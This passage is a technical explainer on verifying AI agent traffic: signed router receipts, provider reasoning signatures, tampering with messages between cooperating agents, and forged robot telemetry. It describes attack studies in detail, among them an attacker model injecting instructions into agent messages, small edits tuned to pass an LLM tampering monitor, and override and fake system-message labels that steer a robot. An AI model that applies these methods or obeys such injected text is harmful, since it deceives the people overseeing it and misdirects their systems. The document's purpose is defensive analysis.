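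Suppose Mill Lane Books' contract requires the router to try provider A first and use provider B only if A times out. A router that goes straight to B because B is cheaper breaks the contract. At the end of the reply, the TEE signs a record of every attempt, the number of tokens the provider reported, the expected charge and a hash of the complete reply. The client compares the record with its contract and with the reply it received. In one test, Wang and Tian deleted a failed first attempt from the record, and the client's verifier rejected the result.

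The charge follows from a formula:

charge = (pᵢ(nᵢ − n_c) + p_c n_c + pₒ nₒ) / 1,000,000

Here nᵢ, n_c and nₒ are the numbers of input, cached input and output tokens, and each p is the corresponding price per million tokens. With 20,000 input tokens, 15,000 of them cached, 1,000 output tokens, and prices of 2, 0.20 and 10 euros, the charge is 2.3 cents. The client can detect a router that bills more than the formula gives, but not a provider that miscounts its own tokens.

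An operator can withhold the record. The client then has a reply but no confirmation of the complete transaction, so its agent program should not pay until the record arrives and passes the checks.

Anyone who obtains a copy of the record can also see details such as the route, the token counts and the charge. The hashes don't reveal the text directly, but someone who suspects a request was one of two possibilities can hash both and see which one matches. AEX has the same weakness with short, predictable requests. Guan recommends a random nonce to make requests harder to link, but the issuer repeats the nonce in the attestation, so anyone who holds the attestation can still test guesses.

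### What the checks cost

None of the published overheads comes from customers' everyday traffic. The conditions of each test matter as much as the figures.

| Proposal | Test conditions | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| AEX | Simulated provider on one computer | Median of 0.5 to 1.5 ms to verify a reply |
| AEGIS | TEE with a local stand-in for the provider | Median of 5.7 ms added to a small request |
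| AEGIS | TEE with a real provider, 100 pairs of test requests | Median of 5.3 ms added to the first byte and 19.5 ms to the first token |
| Gateway receipts | Controlled software path without a TEE | 0.442 ms added to 95th-percentile latency, one request at a time |
| Gateway receipts | TEE setup for each session | At the 95th percentile, 4.8 ms to verify the attestation and 4.0 ms to open the session |

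Wang and Tian also sent 30 live requests through a TEE to a real provider. All 30 produced a valid record, but each contract allowed only one route, so the rules for switching providers have been tested only under controlled conditions. Under heavier load on the controlled path, throughput peaked at 10,650 requests a second, compared with 13,500 for an ordinary gateway.

AEGIS adds more delay to larger requests, with a median of 52 ms at one megabyte and 183 ms at four. A model call takes about a second, so even the longer delay is tolerable for most agents. Overhead is not the main obstacle to any of the three proposals.

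### Cooperation and stolen keys

A larger obstacle for AEX is that it protects a client from its router only if the provider agrees to sign. The two TEE designs need only the operator and the client to cooperate, but they require more trust from the client.

| | AEX | AEGIS | Gateway receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | The provider, the client and any router that makes permitted changes | The router's operator and the client | The router's operator and the client |
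| What the client must trust | The issuers on its list and their keys | The TEE hardware, the relay code and public certificate authorities | The TEE hardware, the router program, certificate authorities and a key that authenticates the list of approved programs |
| What the operator can still see | The full text of requests and replies | Sizes, timing, the customer's router login, the provider and token counts | Sizes, timing and everything in the receipt |

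The sizes and timing of encrypted pieces can reveal information about a reply. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* cites research that reconstructed text from the lengths of encrypted pieces in a streamed reply. A router's operator is well placed to do this because it sees every piece and can train a reconstruction model on traffic from its own accounts. AEGIS does not yet disguise the sizes.

In AEX, someone who steals a provider's key and can intercept its traffic can sign any false reply as the provider. This remains possible until the provider withdraws the key and clients stop using their stored copies. An expiry date on each attestation doesn't help, because the thief can sign new attestations with later dates.

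The theft of the hardware platform's root key would do AEGIS the most damage. The thief could make any program look like the audited relay, which would also defeat the gateway receipts. Theft of the operator's release key would be less dangerous, because clients that read and rebuild each release would reject a malicious one. The remaining risk would be to clients that accept a new version because it is signed.

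Wang and Tian's TEE generates new keys each time it starts, one for the encrypted connection and another for signing records. Someone who stole only the signing key could forge a record but could not change the encrypted reply. The operator has to shut down a compromised TEE, because removing it from the list of available machines leaves its keys in memory. The provider's credentials reach this TEE in encrypted form, so the operator's ordinary system never holds them in plain text. AEGIS stores the credentials outside the TEE, where someone who broke into the router could find them.

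### Signatures that only the provider can verify

Anthropic and Google already attach fields called signatures to parts of their models' replies, but for a different purpose. A model that reasons before it answers may need the same reasoning at the next step, so the provider encrypts the reasoning and sends it to the client, which returns it with the next request.

Google's *Thought signatures* describes these signatures as encrypted representations of the model's reasoning. Gemini 3 attaches one to a function call (Google's term for a tool call), and Google's service rejects the next request if the signature is missing. Anthropic likewise describes the signature on Claude's reasoning as an encrypted copy of that reasoning, which the client passes back unchanged. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, the service uses the signature to verify that Claude generated the returned reasoning.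 OpenAI offers encrypted reasoning for a similar purpose, for example when a customer doesn't let it store the conversation.

Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* tested these fields and found what appears to be authenticated encryption, which hides the content and lets anyone with the secret key detect any change. It found no digital signature in Anthropic's version. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, notes that Anthropic keeps the key and never sends it to the user's computer. The agent program therefore cannot use the field to verify anything.

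A router can still move Mill Lane's appointment without disturbing the encrypted reasoning:

1. The provider returns a calendar call for 10:00 with its encrypted reasoning.
2. The router changes the time to 11:00 and leaves the encrypted field alone.
3. The agent program creates the event at 11:00.
4. The agent program sends back the call, the result and the encrypted field. The router changes both times back to 10:00.
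5. The provider verifies the field, finds it intact and continues.

The provider runs its check after the event is in the calendar, on a version of the conversation that the router has repaired. The fields also leave much of a reply uncovered. Google attaches a signature only to the first of several parallel function calls, and it documents a placeholder that lets clients skip validation for calls they bring in from another model. In an example from Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, the reasoning has a signature but the answer has none.

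Helix (2026) shows how little the client is involved in the provider's check. Helix runs a proxy for a message format in which Gemini's signatures went missing, so tool calls failed at the second step. Helix fixed this by storing the signatures itself. The fix is sensible, but it lets a relay satisfy the check on the client's behalf.

Anthropic is also introducing a policy called preserved thinking, which concerns keeping reasoning blocks consistent. Anthropic says it applies to Claude Fable 5.2 for all accounts and to Claude Opus 5.5 for accounts created since 31 August 2026. Stricter checks by the provider may catch a careless router, but the client still has nothing to verify.

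A client could verify a whole reply if the provider signed it and published the public key. Google and Anthropic describe their current signatures as data for clients to send back, not as proof for customers. Liu and colleagues reported earlier in 2026 that no provider enforced integrity all the way to the client, and *The Proxy Knows Too Much* lists signed replies as something each provider would have to opt into. A provider may have started signing replies since then. At least one open-source gateway that runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE) already signs hashes of replies, but its signature can't show whether a reply was changed before it reached the gateway.

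### What a valid signature does not show

Even a provider's signature on the whole reply would not show which model wrote it, and some services do substitute models. Guan cites an audit of unofficial services in which 45.83 per cent of the endpoints evaluated failed a test that infers the model from its answers. AEX would expose a reseller that requested a cheaper model from the provider, as long as the client had bound the model field, but not a provider that accepted a request for one model and ran another. The gateway receipts have the same limit, since they record the model name in the TEE's request.

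Stronger evidence would require the provider to run the model itself in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and let clients check the program. Some services do this, but their customers can use only the models those services host.

A hidden prompt would also escape detection. The request commitment covers what the client sent and any changes that routers declared. The provider can add instructions after receiving the request and still truthfully sign that the reply answered it. AEGIS does not help, because its protection stops when the request reaches the provider.

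AEX does not necessarily prevent a router from choosing among genuine replies either. A router could send the same request ten times, read the ten signed replies and deliver the one its operator prefers. All ten would carry the client's nonce, so the provider would have to reject repeated nonces to prevent this. It would be much harder for an AEGIS operator to do this because it cannot read the replies.

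Finally, a signed answer can still be false, just as a signed sensor reading can be inaccurate. Suppose a stranger sends Mill Lane Books a forged invoice from Harbour Print, and the model treats it as genuine and calls the payment tool with the stranger's account number. Even if the provider signs the reply, no router alters it, and every commitment matches, the payment still goes to the stranger.

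## Messages altered between cooperating agents

Developers often divide a job among several agents, which act on one another's messages much as a single agent acts on a tool result. Suppose Mill Lane Books uses one agent to read Harbour Print's invoice, a second to compare it with the order, and a third to prepare the payment. If somebody changes the first agent's message on its way to the second, the second may reach a wrong conclusion and unknowingly pass it to the third, which then receives false information from a genuine sender.

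### An attacker who controls one agent's incoming messages

He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, named this an Agent-in-the-Middle attack. Their attacker could read and replace the messages that reached one agent, the victim. It knew the task but not the models or the layout of the system, and it could not touch the agents, their tools or any other messages. The attack repeats four steps:

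1. The attacker's own language model intercepts the messages addressed to the victim.
2. It judges how far its previous instruction advanced the attacker's goal.
3. It writes a new instruction that fits the victim's role and the conversation so far, and sends it to the victim.
4. The victim answers the other agents, and its answer carries the attacker's influence to them.

The researchers built small teams of agents with two software frameworks, AutoGen and Camel. GPT-4o was the default model for the agents and the attacker, though some tests compared it with other GPT models. In a chain layout, each agent passes its work to the next. In a tree, pairs of agents discuss the task and report to a parent. In a complete layout, every agent can message every other, and in a random one the connections change from task to task.

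For the targeted goal, the attacker had to make the system produce a particular wrong output. On multiple-choice questions in biology and physics, this meant shifting the answer by four letters, for example from A to E. On programming tasks, it meant adding a function that lists the files in users' folders. For denial of service, the attacker had to make the system refuse the task. The table shows the range of success rates across both frameworks.

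| Layout | Targeted, multiple choice | Targeted, code | Denial of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 77.4–93.1% | 95.2–98.5% | 84.5–99.3% |
| Tree | 40.7–52.3% | 90.4–94.7% | 69.5–93.7% |
| Complete | 43.9–72.6% | 92.4–96.3% | 74.8–97.1% |
| Random | 40.8–61.2% | 73.1–82.6% | 63.8–96.3% |

He et al. suggest that the code attack did well because the requested program still works with an extra function added, so the other agents have little reason to object. A wrong answer to a question is easier to spot. Ordinary code could also have caught the wrong answers in this attack, because the questions offer only the answers A to D and the attack always produced a letter beyond D.

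The chain did worst because everything the victim writes goes to the next agent, and nobody replies. In a complete layout, honest agents can challenge a strange claim. In the tree, the attacker intercepted messages only at the lowest level and lost its influence once the pair of agents there had reported to their parent. These explanations are plausible, but the victim's position can matter more than the layout. In AutoGen's complete layout, moving the attack from the second speaker to the third raised targeted success on biology questions from 43.9 to 95.3 per cent. The ranking of layouts is also uncertain for Camel, because one table in the paper lists its biology results as 48.7 per cent for the tree and 68.2 per cent for the complete layout, while two others swap the figures.

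The targeted attack succeeded more often in MetaGPT than in ChatDev, two ready-made systems for writing software. In MetaGPT, which works as a chain, it succeeded in 75.7 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the victim and the task. In ChatDev, it never worked through the agents playing the chief executive and the chief product officer, but it succeeded in 45.4 to 69.3 per cent of cases through the two agents involved in coding. ChatDev fixes the goal and the expected output of each phase, which leaves less room for unrelated instructions.

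### The attack on newer models

GPT-4o is now an old model, but Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack with Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *MIRROR*. The original code was not public, so they reimplemented the attack from its published description, and they advise treating their absolute rates as indicative only.

In AutoGen, the attack succeeded on every programming task in every layout. In Camel, its success rate averaged 37.0 per cent on one set of programming tasks and 27.5 per cent on the other, far below the original results. On multiple-choice questions, the success rate in Camel ranged from 1.4 to 89.8 per cent depending on the layout. MetaGPT with Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 90 per cent of cases on one set of programming tasks and 100 per cent on the other.

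The vulnerability therefore persists in the two models newer than GPT-4o, but the percentages depend heavily on the framework and on details of the attack. Neither model is among the strongest of 2026, so these results don't show how often the attack would succeed against the strongest ones.

### Changes small enough to pass inspection

The Agent-in-the-Middle attacker sends its victim arguments, sometimes in a tone that allows no discussion, which a monitor can notice. In *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) designed an attack called MAST that makes small edits over several rounds of conversation. They trained a model to plan the sequence by searching through possible edits and learning from the more effective ones. The model could also leave the messages in a round unchanged.

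MAST accepts an edit only if the new message stays close to the original. Software turns both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compares them. The similarity must reach 0.80 for the core of the sentence (who does what to what) and exceed 0.92 for the whole message. The model is also instructed to keep the length within 15 per cent of the original.

Small edits were enough to mislead agents on a physics question about two identical capacitors in series, which have a combined capacitance of C/2. MAST changed this to 2C in the first agent's message, made much the same change to the second agent's message in the next round, and changed nothing in the third. In the fourth round, two of the three agents gave the attacker's answer. For Mill Lane Books, changing one digit in an account number would be an equally small edit.

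To measure detection, Yan and colleagues had a Llama 3.1 70B model inspect the messages for tampering. MAST scored between 67.5 and 82.6 for stealth, against 12.1 to 48.5 for Agent-in-the-Middle. The score appears to be the share of messages that the inspector passed. If so, the inspector flagged 17.4 to 32.5 per cent of messages under MAST and 51.5 to 87.9 per cent under Agent-in-the-Middle. Without the similarity limit on the core of the sentence, MAST's average score on the more complex tasks fell from 78.6 to 53.6, so the limits account for much of the gain.

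MAST reached its goal in 71.8 to 95.3 per cent of cases. This range cannot be compared with the earlier one because MAST sets its own goal for each task and can select an easy one. When the agents used GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, its success rate was mostly lower, at 63.1 to 86.3 per cent.

### When an attacker can reach the messages

Both studies assume the attacker already has access to the channel, so they measure how much damage tampering does but not how often anyone has the opportunity. Yan and colleagues note that AutoGen and MetaGPT mostly pass messages by function calls or between processes on one machine, where there is no network link to intercept. Someone who can alter that machine's memory can usually also alter the agents and any keys and checks stored there. If all three of Mill Lane's agents run in one program, the owner faces more serious risks than an attack on the messages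 between them.

The assumption is more realistic when the agents belong to different companies. Lun and colleagues have in mind agents that communicate through a gateway or message broker, which relays messages between them. Like a router, this service can read and change everything it relays. The operator of a queue or shared database that holds messages until an agent collects them can do the same, as can the operator of a program that shortens long messages to save tokens.

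Even when all the agents run in one process, a router between them and their models can alter their messages, because the first agent's message is part of the request the program sends when the second agent takes its turn. A signature between the agents would not help, because the program verifies it before sending the request. A provider's signature over the request, as in AEX, would reveal the change.

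### What a signature on each message stops

A2A lets a company sign its agent card, but Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, point out that it defines no integrity fields for the messages themselves. Developers have to add them. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) does this in a test system for healthcare. For each request from agent i to agent j, the sender's program builds an envelope

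S = (i, j, message ID, time, nonce, H(text), H(metadata))

and signs it with i's private key, where H is a hash function. The receiver's program checks the sender's identity, the freshness of the message, the hashes and the signature, and only then marks the nonce as used. The order is important. If the program marked the nonce first, an attacker could copy it from a real message into a forged one, deliver the forgery first and cause the program to reject the real message as a duplicate.

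A MAC would also work, but if three agents share one key, each can pose as either of the others. Giving every pair its own key takes n(n − 1)/2 keys for n agents, or 45 for ten, whereas signatures need only ten key pairs.

If every link to the victim carries such signatures, both attacks fail. The Agent-in-the-Middle attacker has no key to sign its instruction. MAST keeps its altered messages similar to the originals, but this doesn't help against a hash, because even replacing C/2 with 2C changes it. Chen and colleagues ran a comparable test in which a relay altered a user's requirements as they passed between agents. With Qwen3-8B, final decisions broke a requirement 79.2 percentage points more often when the list of requirements was unsigned, and none broke one when it was signed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the second result follows from the mathematics of signatures, so the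 experiment is useful for showing how much harm the signature prevented.

If a relay shortens a message, even for an innocent reason, this protection forces the receiver to refuse it or ask for the original. An attacker can still stop the work by damaging or discarding messages, but the system then halts with an error that the owner can see.

### Old messages and messages out of order

*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) warns that an attacker could resend an approval from an earlier interaction, because agents may rely on stored approvals. The resent message would still have a valid signature. *Agent Transfer Protocol* (2026), a proposal for messages between agents on different domains, accepts only messages with timestamps from the last 300 seconds or, to allow for clock differences, up to 60 seconds in the future. The receiver stores each combination of sender and nonce within that window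 and rejects duplicates. If it has no room to store more combinations, it returns a temporary error instead of accepting a message it cannot check.

An attacker can still hold back a new message for almost five minutes or deliver two in the wrong order. Suppose Mill Lane's second agent writes "pay the invoice" and then "stop, the account number has changed". If the messages arrive in reverse, the third agent reads "pay the invoice" last, and both messages are new and have valid signatures. A sequence number inside the signed part reveals the swap, or a gap when a message is missing. As with a streamed reply, the third agent also needs signed confirmation that it has the last message.

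*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) ties each message to a task and a step. An honest agent accepts only one message for each task and step. It keeps a record of that message until the task's deadline, then rejects all further messages for the task. A dishonest agent with a valid key can still send two other agents different versions of the same step. The protocol cannot prevent this, but it exposes the conflict afterwards if both versions reach honest agents or the user.

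### A majority vote without keys

Lun and colleagues consider keys a burden for agent systems because somebody has to issue, store and replace them. MIRROR instead sends each message by several routes. With five routes, three carry the message and its hash, and two carry only the hash. The receiver accepts a hash if it arrives on more than half of the routes, then takes the message from any route that delivered a matching copy. An attacker on two routes can change the message and recompute the hash there, but the other three routes still deliver the original hash, which the receiver accepts.

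Up to that limit, the scheme also prevents the attacker from blocking the message by discarding it, which a signature on a single route can't do. The scheme works only if the routes are independent. Five routes through one provider offer no protection against that provider, while five routes divided two, two and one among three providers withstand the loss of any one provider. In the experiments, the attack success rate was zero while the attacker held fewer than half of the routes and 100 per cent above that, as follows from the rule for counting votes. All the simulated routes shared one backend, so the experiments did not test independence.

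MIRROR also exposes the plain text to three delivery services when one would be enough. A signed message needs only one honest route to arrive intact, so a company that can manage keys gains more from signing messages than from adding routes.

### An honest agent that signs the wrong thing

A signature does not help if the message was already wrong when the sender signed it. *PCM* (2026) gives the example of an agent that asks another to refund 120 dollars on an order. If somebody has injected instructions into the first agent, or if it has reported a failed tool call as a success, its signature is still genuine and the second agent pays the refund.

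Chen and colleagues measured this failure in a system where one agent copies each requirement from the user's request word for word and adds a condition that a program can test. Code discards any item whose quotation does not appear in the request, signs the list, and later tests the final decision against every condition. The researchers added one hostile line before the signing step and counted the decisions that broke one of the user's real requirements.

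| Model | No attacker | Hostile line before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

Every bad decision under this attack came from a list that was already wrong when the code signed it. All three models are small, and a stronger one might copy the requirements more reliably. Chen and colleagues also designed checks to run before signing, which blocked all the injected decisions. However, the word lists behind the checks came from the same fixed attack templates, so this result is a best case. The checks also refused 45.8 per cent of honest requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1 per cent with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2 per cent with gemma-4-12b.

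*PCM* proposes that messages carry evidence. An agent that claims a tool call succeeded must attach the log record of that call, with proof that the record belongs to a signed log. This would catch the false report of success in the refund example. A false claim could still get through with a true but irrelevant record attached, unless the receiver has a rule for which records support which claims.

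### Scoring a message by its content

A system can also judge messages by what they contain, without any keys. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, a paper from partly the same team as the Agent-in-the-Middle study, score each message for factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity and quality of language. The scores come from the attention weights of a language model, which show how much it draws on each token. For one attention head (one of the parallel units that compute these weights) in one layer, the program combines the weights α of a message with n tokens into

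a = (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)^(1/n)

and averages the result over all layers. Six simple statistical models turn the averages for all the heads into six probabilities. If any of them exceeds its threshold, the system removes the message. For doubtful facts, it first consults another model with access to a search engine.

The system flagged 79.5–87.1 per cent of messages in the denial-of-service version of Agent-in-the-Middle and 6.7–9.6 per cent of messages in clean runs. The attack's success rate fell from 73.5–94.6 per cent to 14.1–24.8 per cent. This reduction is useful, but a message urging an agent to refuse its task is about the easiest kind to recognise, and the study did not test edits like MAST's. Detecting a change from C/2 to 2C would depend on the factual accuracy score, which was the weakest and raised false alarms on 33 per cent of harmless samples before the system consulted the search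 engine. The paper describes the system as robust against attackers who know about the scoring, but the study did not test any.

The system can also remove an agent if it flags more than 80 per cent of that agent's messages over the last 20 queries. In the tests, this rule caught every compromised agent and, in clean runs, no honest ones. However, removal is the wrong remedy for an attack in transit, because the victim is an honest agent that receives false messages, and a replacement in the same place would receive them too.

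Content scores can raise doubts about a message that a misled agent has properly signed, which a signature check cannot do. They are therefore better as a second check after authentication than as a substitute for it. If the system wrongly flags 7 per cent of clean messages, and the errors are independent, a job with ten clean messages has a 52 per cent chance (1 − 0.93¹⁰) of having at least one wrongly flagged. Mill Lane Books would do better to have a person review flagged messages than to let the system delete them.

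## A robot that signs false sensor data

The people and programs that supervise a robot often cannot see it. They rely on its telemetry, the camera frames and joint positions that its software reports, to decide whether it has done its job. A robot can put a valid signature on a false report if other software on the same machine changes correct sensor readings before the robot signs them.

### Nodes, topics and a security switch

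Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2) is a collection of libraries and tools for building robots. A robot that uses it runs many small programs called nodes. A node publishes messages on a named channel, called a topic, and every node that subscribes to the topic receives them. One node might publish camera frames, another the position of each joint 30 times a second, and a third the commands that move the arm. Nodes exchange these messages using Data Distribution Service (DDS), a messaging standard, whether they run on one computer or several.

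By default, ROS 2 does not authenticate this traffic. Any program that can reach the network can publish joint positions on the usual topic, and subscribers cannot distinguish them from the arm's own.

Secure ROS 2 (SROS 2) is the set of features that closes this gap. Fazzari (2019), in *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration*, describes how it uses three parts of the DDS security standard. For authentication, each participant holds a private key and a certificate from an authority that the others trust. For access control, a signed permissions file lists the topics that a participant may read or write. For the messages themselves, the system uses authenticated encryption. (The tag on each message is strictly a MAC, although people commonly speak of signed messages.)

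The owner has to switch these features on. According to the ROS 2 documentation, a node with faulty security settings will still start, without protection, unless the owner also chooses strict enforcement. Protected nodes do not communicate with unprotected ones, so a single misconfigured node is usually cut off from the others. But if every node lacks its security files, the whole robot runs unprotected and appears to work normally.

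In ROS 2, a key and its permissions belong to an enclave. The design documents allow one enclave per process, per robot or even per swarm. *Understanding the security keystore* describes the simplest arrangement, in which all processes share one enclave. A valid message then shows only that some program in the enclave sent it. Separate enclaves narrow down the sender, but the key still belongs to a program on an ordinary computer, and the camera has no key of its own.

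### An arm that did one thing and reported another

In September 2026, Shen, Geng and colleagues showed in *Seeing is Not Believing* that malicious code with only the ordinary permissions of a robot's application could change messages after the application produced them and before Secure ROS 2 protected them. Secure ROS 2 then encrypted and authenticated the false messages like any others. The attack broke no encryption, stole no keys and left the official ROS 2 files unchanged.

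Suppose Harbour Print has a robot arm that puts bound books into a box. A second machine seals the box once the arm's joint positions and a closing photograph show that the book is inside. The attack would proceed as follows:

1. The arm's control program issues the commands for packing the book.
2. The malicious code diverts them to the attacker's computer, where a simulated arm carries them out.
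3. The attacker steers the real arm from a keyboard, watching through the robot's own camera, and drops the book on the floor.
4. The simulated arm's joint positions replace the real ones, and a generated picture replaces the closing photograph.
5. The sealing machine verifies the messages, finds a normal packing job and seals an empty box.

The control program also receives the false readings, so it keeps planning the next steps of a job that is happening only in the simulation.

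To do this, the attacker needs code running in the same software environment as the robot's application. Shen and colleagues assume that it arrives in a tampered package or container (a ready-made bundle of software). The attacker doesn't need administrator rights, physical access or the robot's credentials. The researchers counted 4,429 ROS-related container images on Docker, a platform for distributing such bundles. Major verified publishers accounted for 89.8 per cent of the 74.7 million downloads, and about 4,400 other images accounted for the remaining 7.6 million. The researchers say this shows that the route exists, not that any of the images is malicious. Even the security software can carry the malicious code. *SoK*, a review of 96 papers by Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), cites a trojanised Secure ROS 2 package as an example of a compromised software supply chain.

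This foothold is serious even without forged readings, because an attacker who has it can steer the arm. Forging the readings helps hide the steering. The attacker could also send nonsensical readings until the sealing machine stops, although the trials did not test this.

Shen and colleagues ran a task in which the arm picked up an object and put it down elsewhere, 100 times with Secure ROS 2 and 100 times without. The attack counted as successful if the arm carried out unauthorised actions while the operator's display showed the normal task, and it succeeded in all 200 trials. The display draws whatever data it receives, so the result shows that the substitution worked reliably, but not whether an attentive operator would have noticed something odd.

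The substitution was also fast. The delay in handing a message to the middleware stayed below 3 ms, compared with 33 ms between joint readings, and no messages were lost. The reported jitter, the variation in that delay, is about 3 ms in the abstract, 2 ms in the introduction and 4 ms in the results. If no single delay exceeded 3 ms, the standard deviation could not be more than 1.5 ms, so these figures probably describe different measurements or averages. All of them are small compared with 33 ms, but the researchers did not test a detector based on timing.

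The researchers reported the problem to the ROS 2 developers, who acknowledged it and discussed it at a meeting of the project's management committee. The paper mentions no fix.

### What four detectors missed

A verifier that cannot trust the source of a reading can still check whether the reading is physically plausible. Shen and colleagues built four such checks and replayed the attack 100 times against each. They also tested raw simulator data, without the refinements that make it resemble a real arm's output.

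| Check | What it flags | Raw simulator data missed | Full forgery missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Positions, speeds or forces outside those in real recordings | 97% | 98% |
| Position against speed | A reported speed that does not match the change in position | 11% | 100% |
| Joint against joint | Tremors without the pattern that connected joints share | 5% | 95% |
| Learned model | Readings that follow one another differently from those of real hardware | 13% | 87% |

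The second check uses simple arithmetic:

speed ≈ (position now − previous position) / time between readings

The check compares a joint's reported speed with its change in position. At 30 readings a second, a joint that moves 0.02 radians between two readings should report a speed of about 0.6 radians a second. The forged data always passes because its speeds are calculated from the false positions. The check can establish that the two numbers agree, but both may be false.

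The abstract describes the 87 per cent in the last row as success against an "AI-based detector". That detector was a small model trained on genuine recordings to predict each reading from the ones before it. A larger model might do better. If the same rates held, the four checks combined would have caught only 13 to 20 of every 100 attacks, depending on how much their detections overlapped. The researchers don't report how often the checks would flag a genuine run, so it isn't clear how much stricter an owner could make them without causing too many false alarms.

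The checks are still worth running, because three of the four caught most of the raw simulator data. An attacker has to know a lot about the arm to get past them.

The evidence on camera images is weaker. The researchers had an image model redraw the real scene with the simulated arm's final position. They show convincing examples but give no success rate against a detector. They forged only the final picture because they consider forging several live video streams impractical, but they also consider it too expensive to check every live stream in a large warehouse. Harbour Print's sealing machine could request a frame at an unpredictable moment while the arm is moving, instead of checking a full live stream.

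### A genuine picture of a hostile label

An attacker who can't install software on a robot may still be able to put a sign in front of it. In June 2026, Dorzhiev (*RIPA*) tested this on a simulated wheeled robot controlled by a language model. One program read the text on objects in the camera's view. The model used that text to decide whether to drive to zone A or zone B, and another program drove the robot there.

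In this attack, the camera accurately captures text in front of it and the software passes that text along unaltered. Secure ROS 2 would protect every message without stopping the attack. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, an August 2026 survey by Liu, Guo and colleagues, therefore distinguishes hostile content that a sensor reads correctly from signals that corrupt the sensor's measurements, and both from tampering in the middleware. In the first case, the robot treats text in its surroundings as having the authority to direct it.

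Dorzhiev's attack texts named zone A and then tried to redirect the robot to zone B. One told the model to disregard its instructions, one imitated a system message, and one imitated the markers that separate roles in a model's context. Dorzhiev tested each text on each model 100 times.

| Model | Open override | Imitation system message | Imitation role markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99% | 93% | 61% |
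| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two models resisted the open override but obeyed both imitations every time. Dorzhiev suggests that their training taught them to recognise the wording of an override rather than the act, but did not test this. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model did worse than the 8-billion-parameter one. None of the five models is among the strongest of 2026.

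The robot's design also made the attack easier than it should have been, because even in the harmless runs the order to drive to zone A came from a label. Anyone who could print a label could therefore command the robot, and an attacker could probably have succeeded by replacing the label with a plain order to go to zone B. The table is thus better evidence of how the models resolved conflicting text on one label than of whether they would let a label overrule an authenticated owner.

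The attacks worked as well in speech as in print. Dorzhiev generated spoken versions of all three, transcribed each once with Whisper, a speech-recognition model, and ran each transcript 30 times with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The first two attacks succeeded every time. Transcribing the third produced a word error rate of 91.7 per cent and destroyed the imitation markers, but the attack still succeeded in 29 of 30 runs, and the other run timed out.

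Dorzhiev's third channel, LiDAR, belongs to a different category. A LiDAR scanner measures distances with laser light. The attacker used a rogue program to publish false scans on an unprotected ROS 2 topic, without tampering with the scanner itself. Other software converted the scans into a description of nearby obstacles and put it in the model's system prompt. In all 90 attack runs, the robot turned or stopped as the attacker intended. In 30 of those runs, it stopped because the false scan showed obstacles in seven of eight directions, even though the path ahead appeared clear.

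Dorzhiev acknowledges that the same attacker could have published motor commands directly. A false scan is harder to detect afterwards, because the logs show a robot responding sensibly to obstacles. Dorzhiev adds that Secure ROS 2 would block an unauthorised publisher. That would stop an outsider, but if every process shares one enclave with permission to publish to the scan topic, a compromised program on the robot has that permission too.

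Attackers can also deceive a sensor physically. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, lists LiDAR spoofing, which can impair obstacle detection, and GPS spoofing, which can corrupt a robot's estimate of its position. The sensor accurately measures a false signal, and a signing chip inside it would sign the result.

### Matching the remedy to the attack

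Shen and colleagues recommend signing a robot's readings in the sensor hardware. There are at least three other ways to check the readings, and none of the four works against every attack.

| Remedy | Software changes readings before protection | Hostile text or speech in the scene | False laser or satellite signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing in the sensor | Yes | No | No |
| Attested software | Yes, if it covers everything the application loads | No | No |
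| Independent sensors | Yes, if they bypass the compromised computer | Rarely, since they may read the same text | Often, if they measure something different |
| Physical consistency checks | Mainly careless forgeries | No | Sometimes |

#### Signing in the sensor

In the design that Shen and colleagues propose, a secure chip or a TEE in the sensor signs each reading as it takes it, together with a counter that only goes up:

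T = Sign(sensor's private key, counter ‖ reading)

Malicious code in the robot's application can no longer alter a reading or pass off an old one as new. Harbour Print's sealing machine must check this signature itself, because the protection that Secure ROS 2 adds later shows only which enclave sent the message. The machine also needs a record of which sensor is on which arm. Otherwise, an attacker could send it genuine signed readings from another arm that is packing its books properly.

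The sealing machine could catch a delayed reading, which the counter doesn't expose, by sending a nonce for the sensor to include in its next signature. Cropping or compressing a frame invalidates its signature, so the machine may need the original frame, which takes more bandwidth to send.

The main drawback is that signing requires new hardware, and somebody has to register and eventually replace the key in every sensor. Signed readings also don't protect the commands that move the arm. The attacker could still make the arm drop the book on the floor, but the sealing machine would receive the true joint positions and leave the box open.

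#### Attested software

Hardware attestation, which AEGIS uses to identify the program in a router, could also show what is running on a robot, but it would have to cover everything the application loads. Shen and colleagues did not change the official ROS 2 files, so a check limited to those files would have found nothing wrong.

An approved measurement, like a pinned tool definition, is no help if Harbour Print took it from a tampered container. Robot developers often change packages, and someone has to review and approve each new combination. A measurement taken at start-up is also little help in detecting an attacker who takes over the program an hour later.

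#### Independent sensors

The attack on the arm depends on the verifier having no trusted sensor of its own. Harbour Print could put a scale under the box and wire it directly to the sealing machine. The scale would reveal the missing book whatever the arm reported, and the attacker would need to compromise a second device to hide it. A second camera connected to the arm's computer would be much less useful, because the same malicious code might falsify the images from both cameras.

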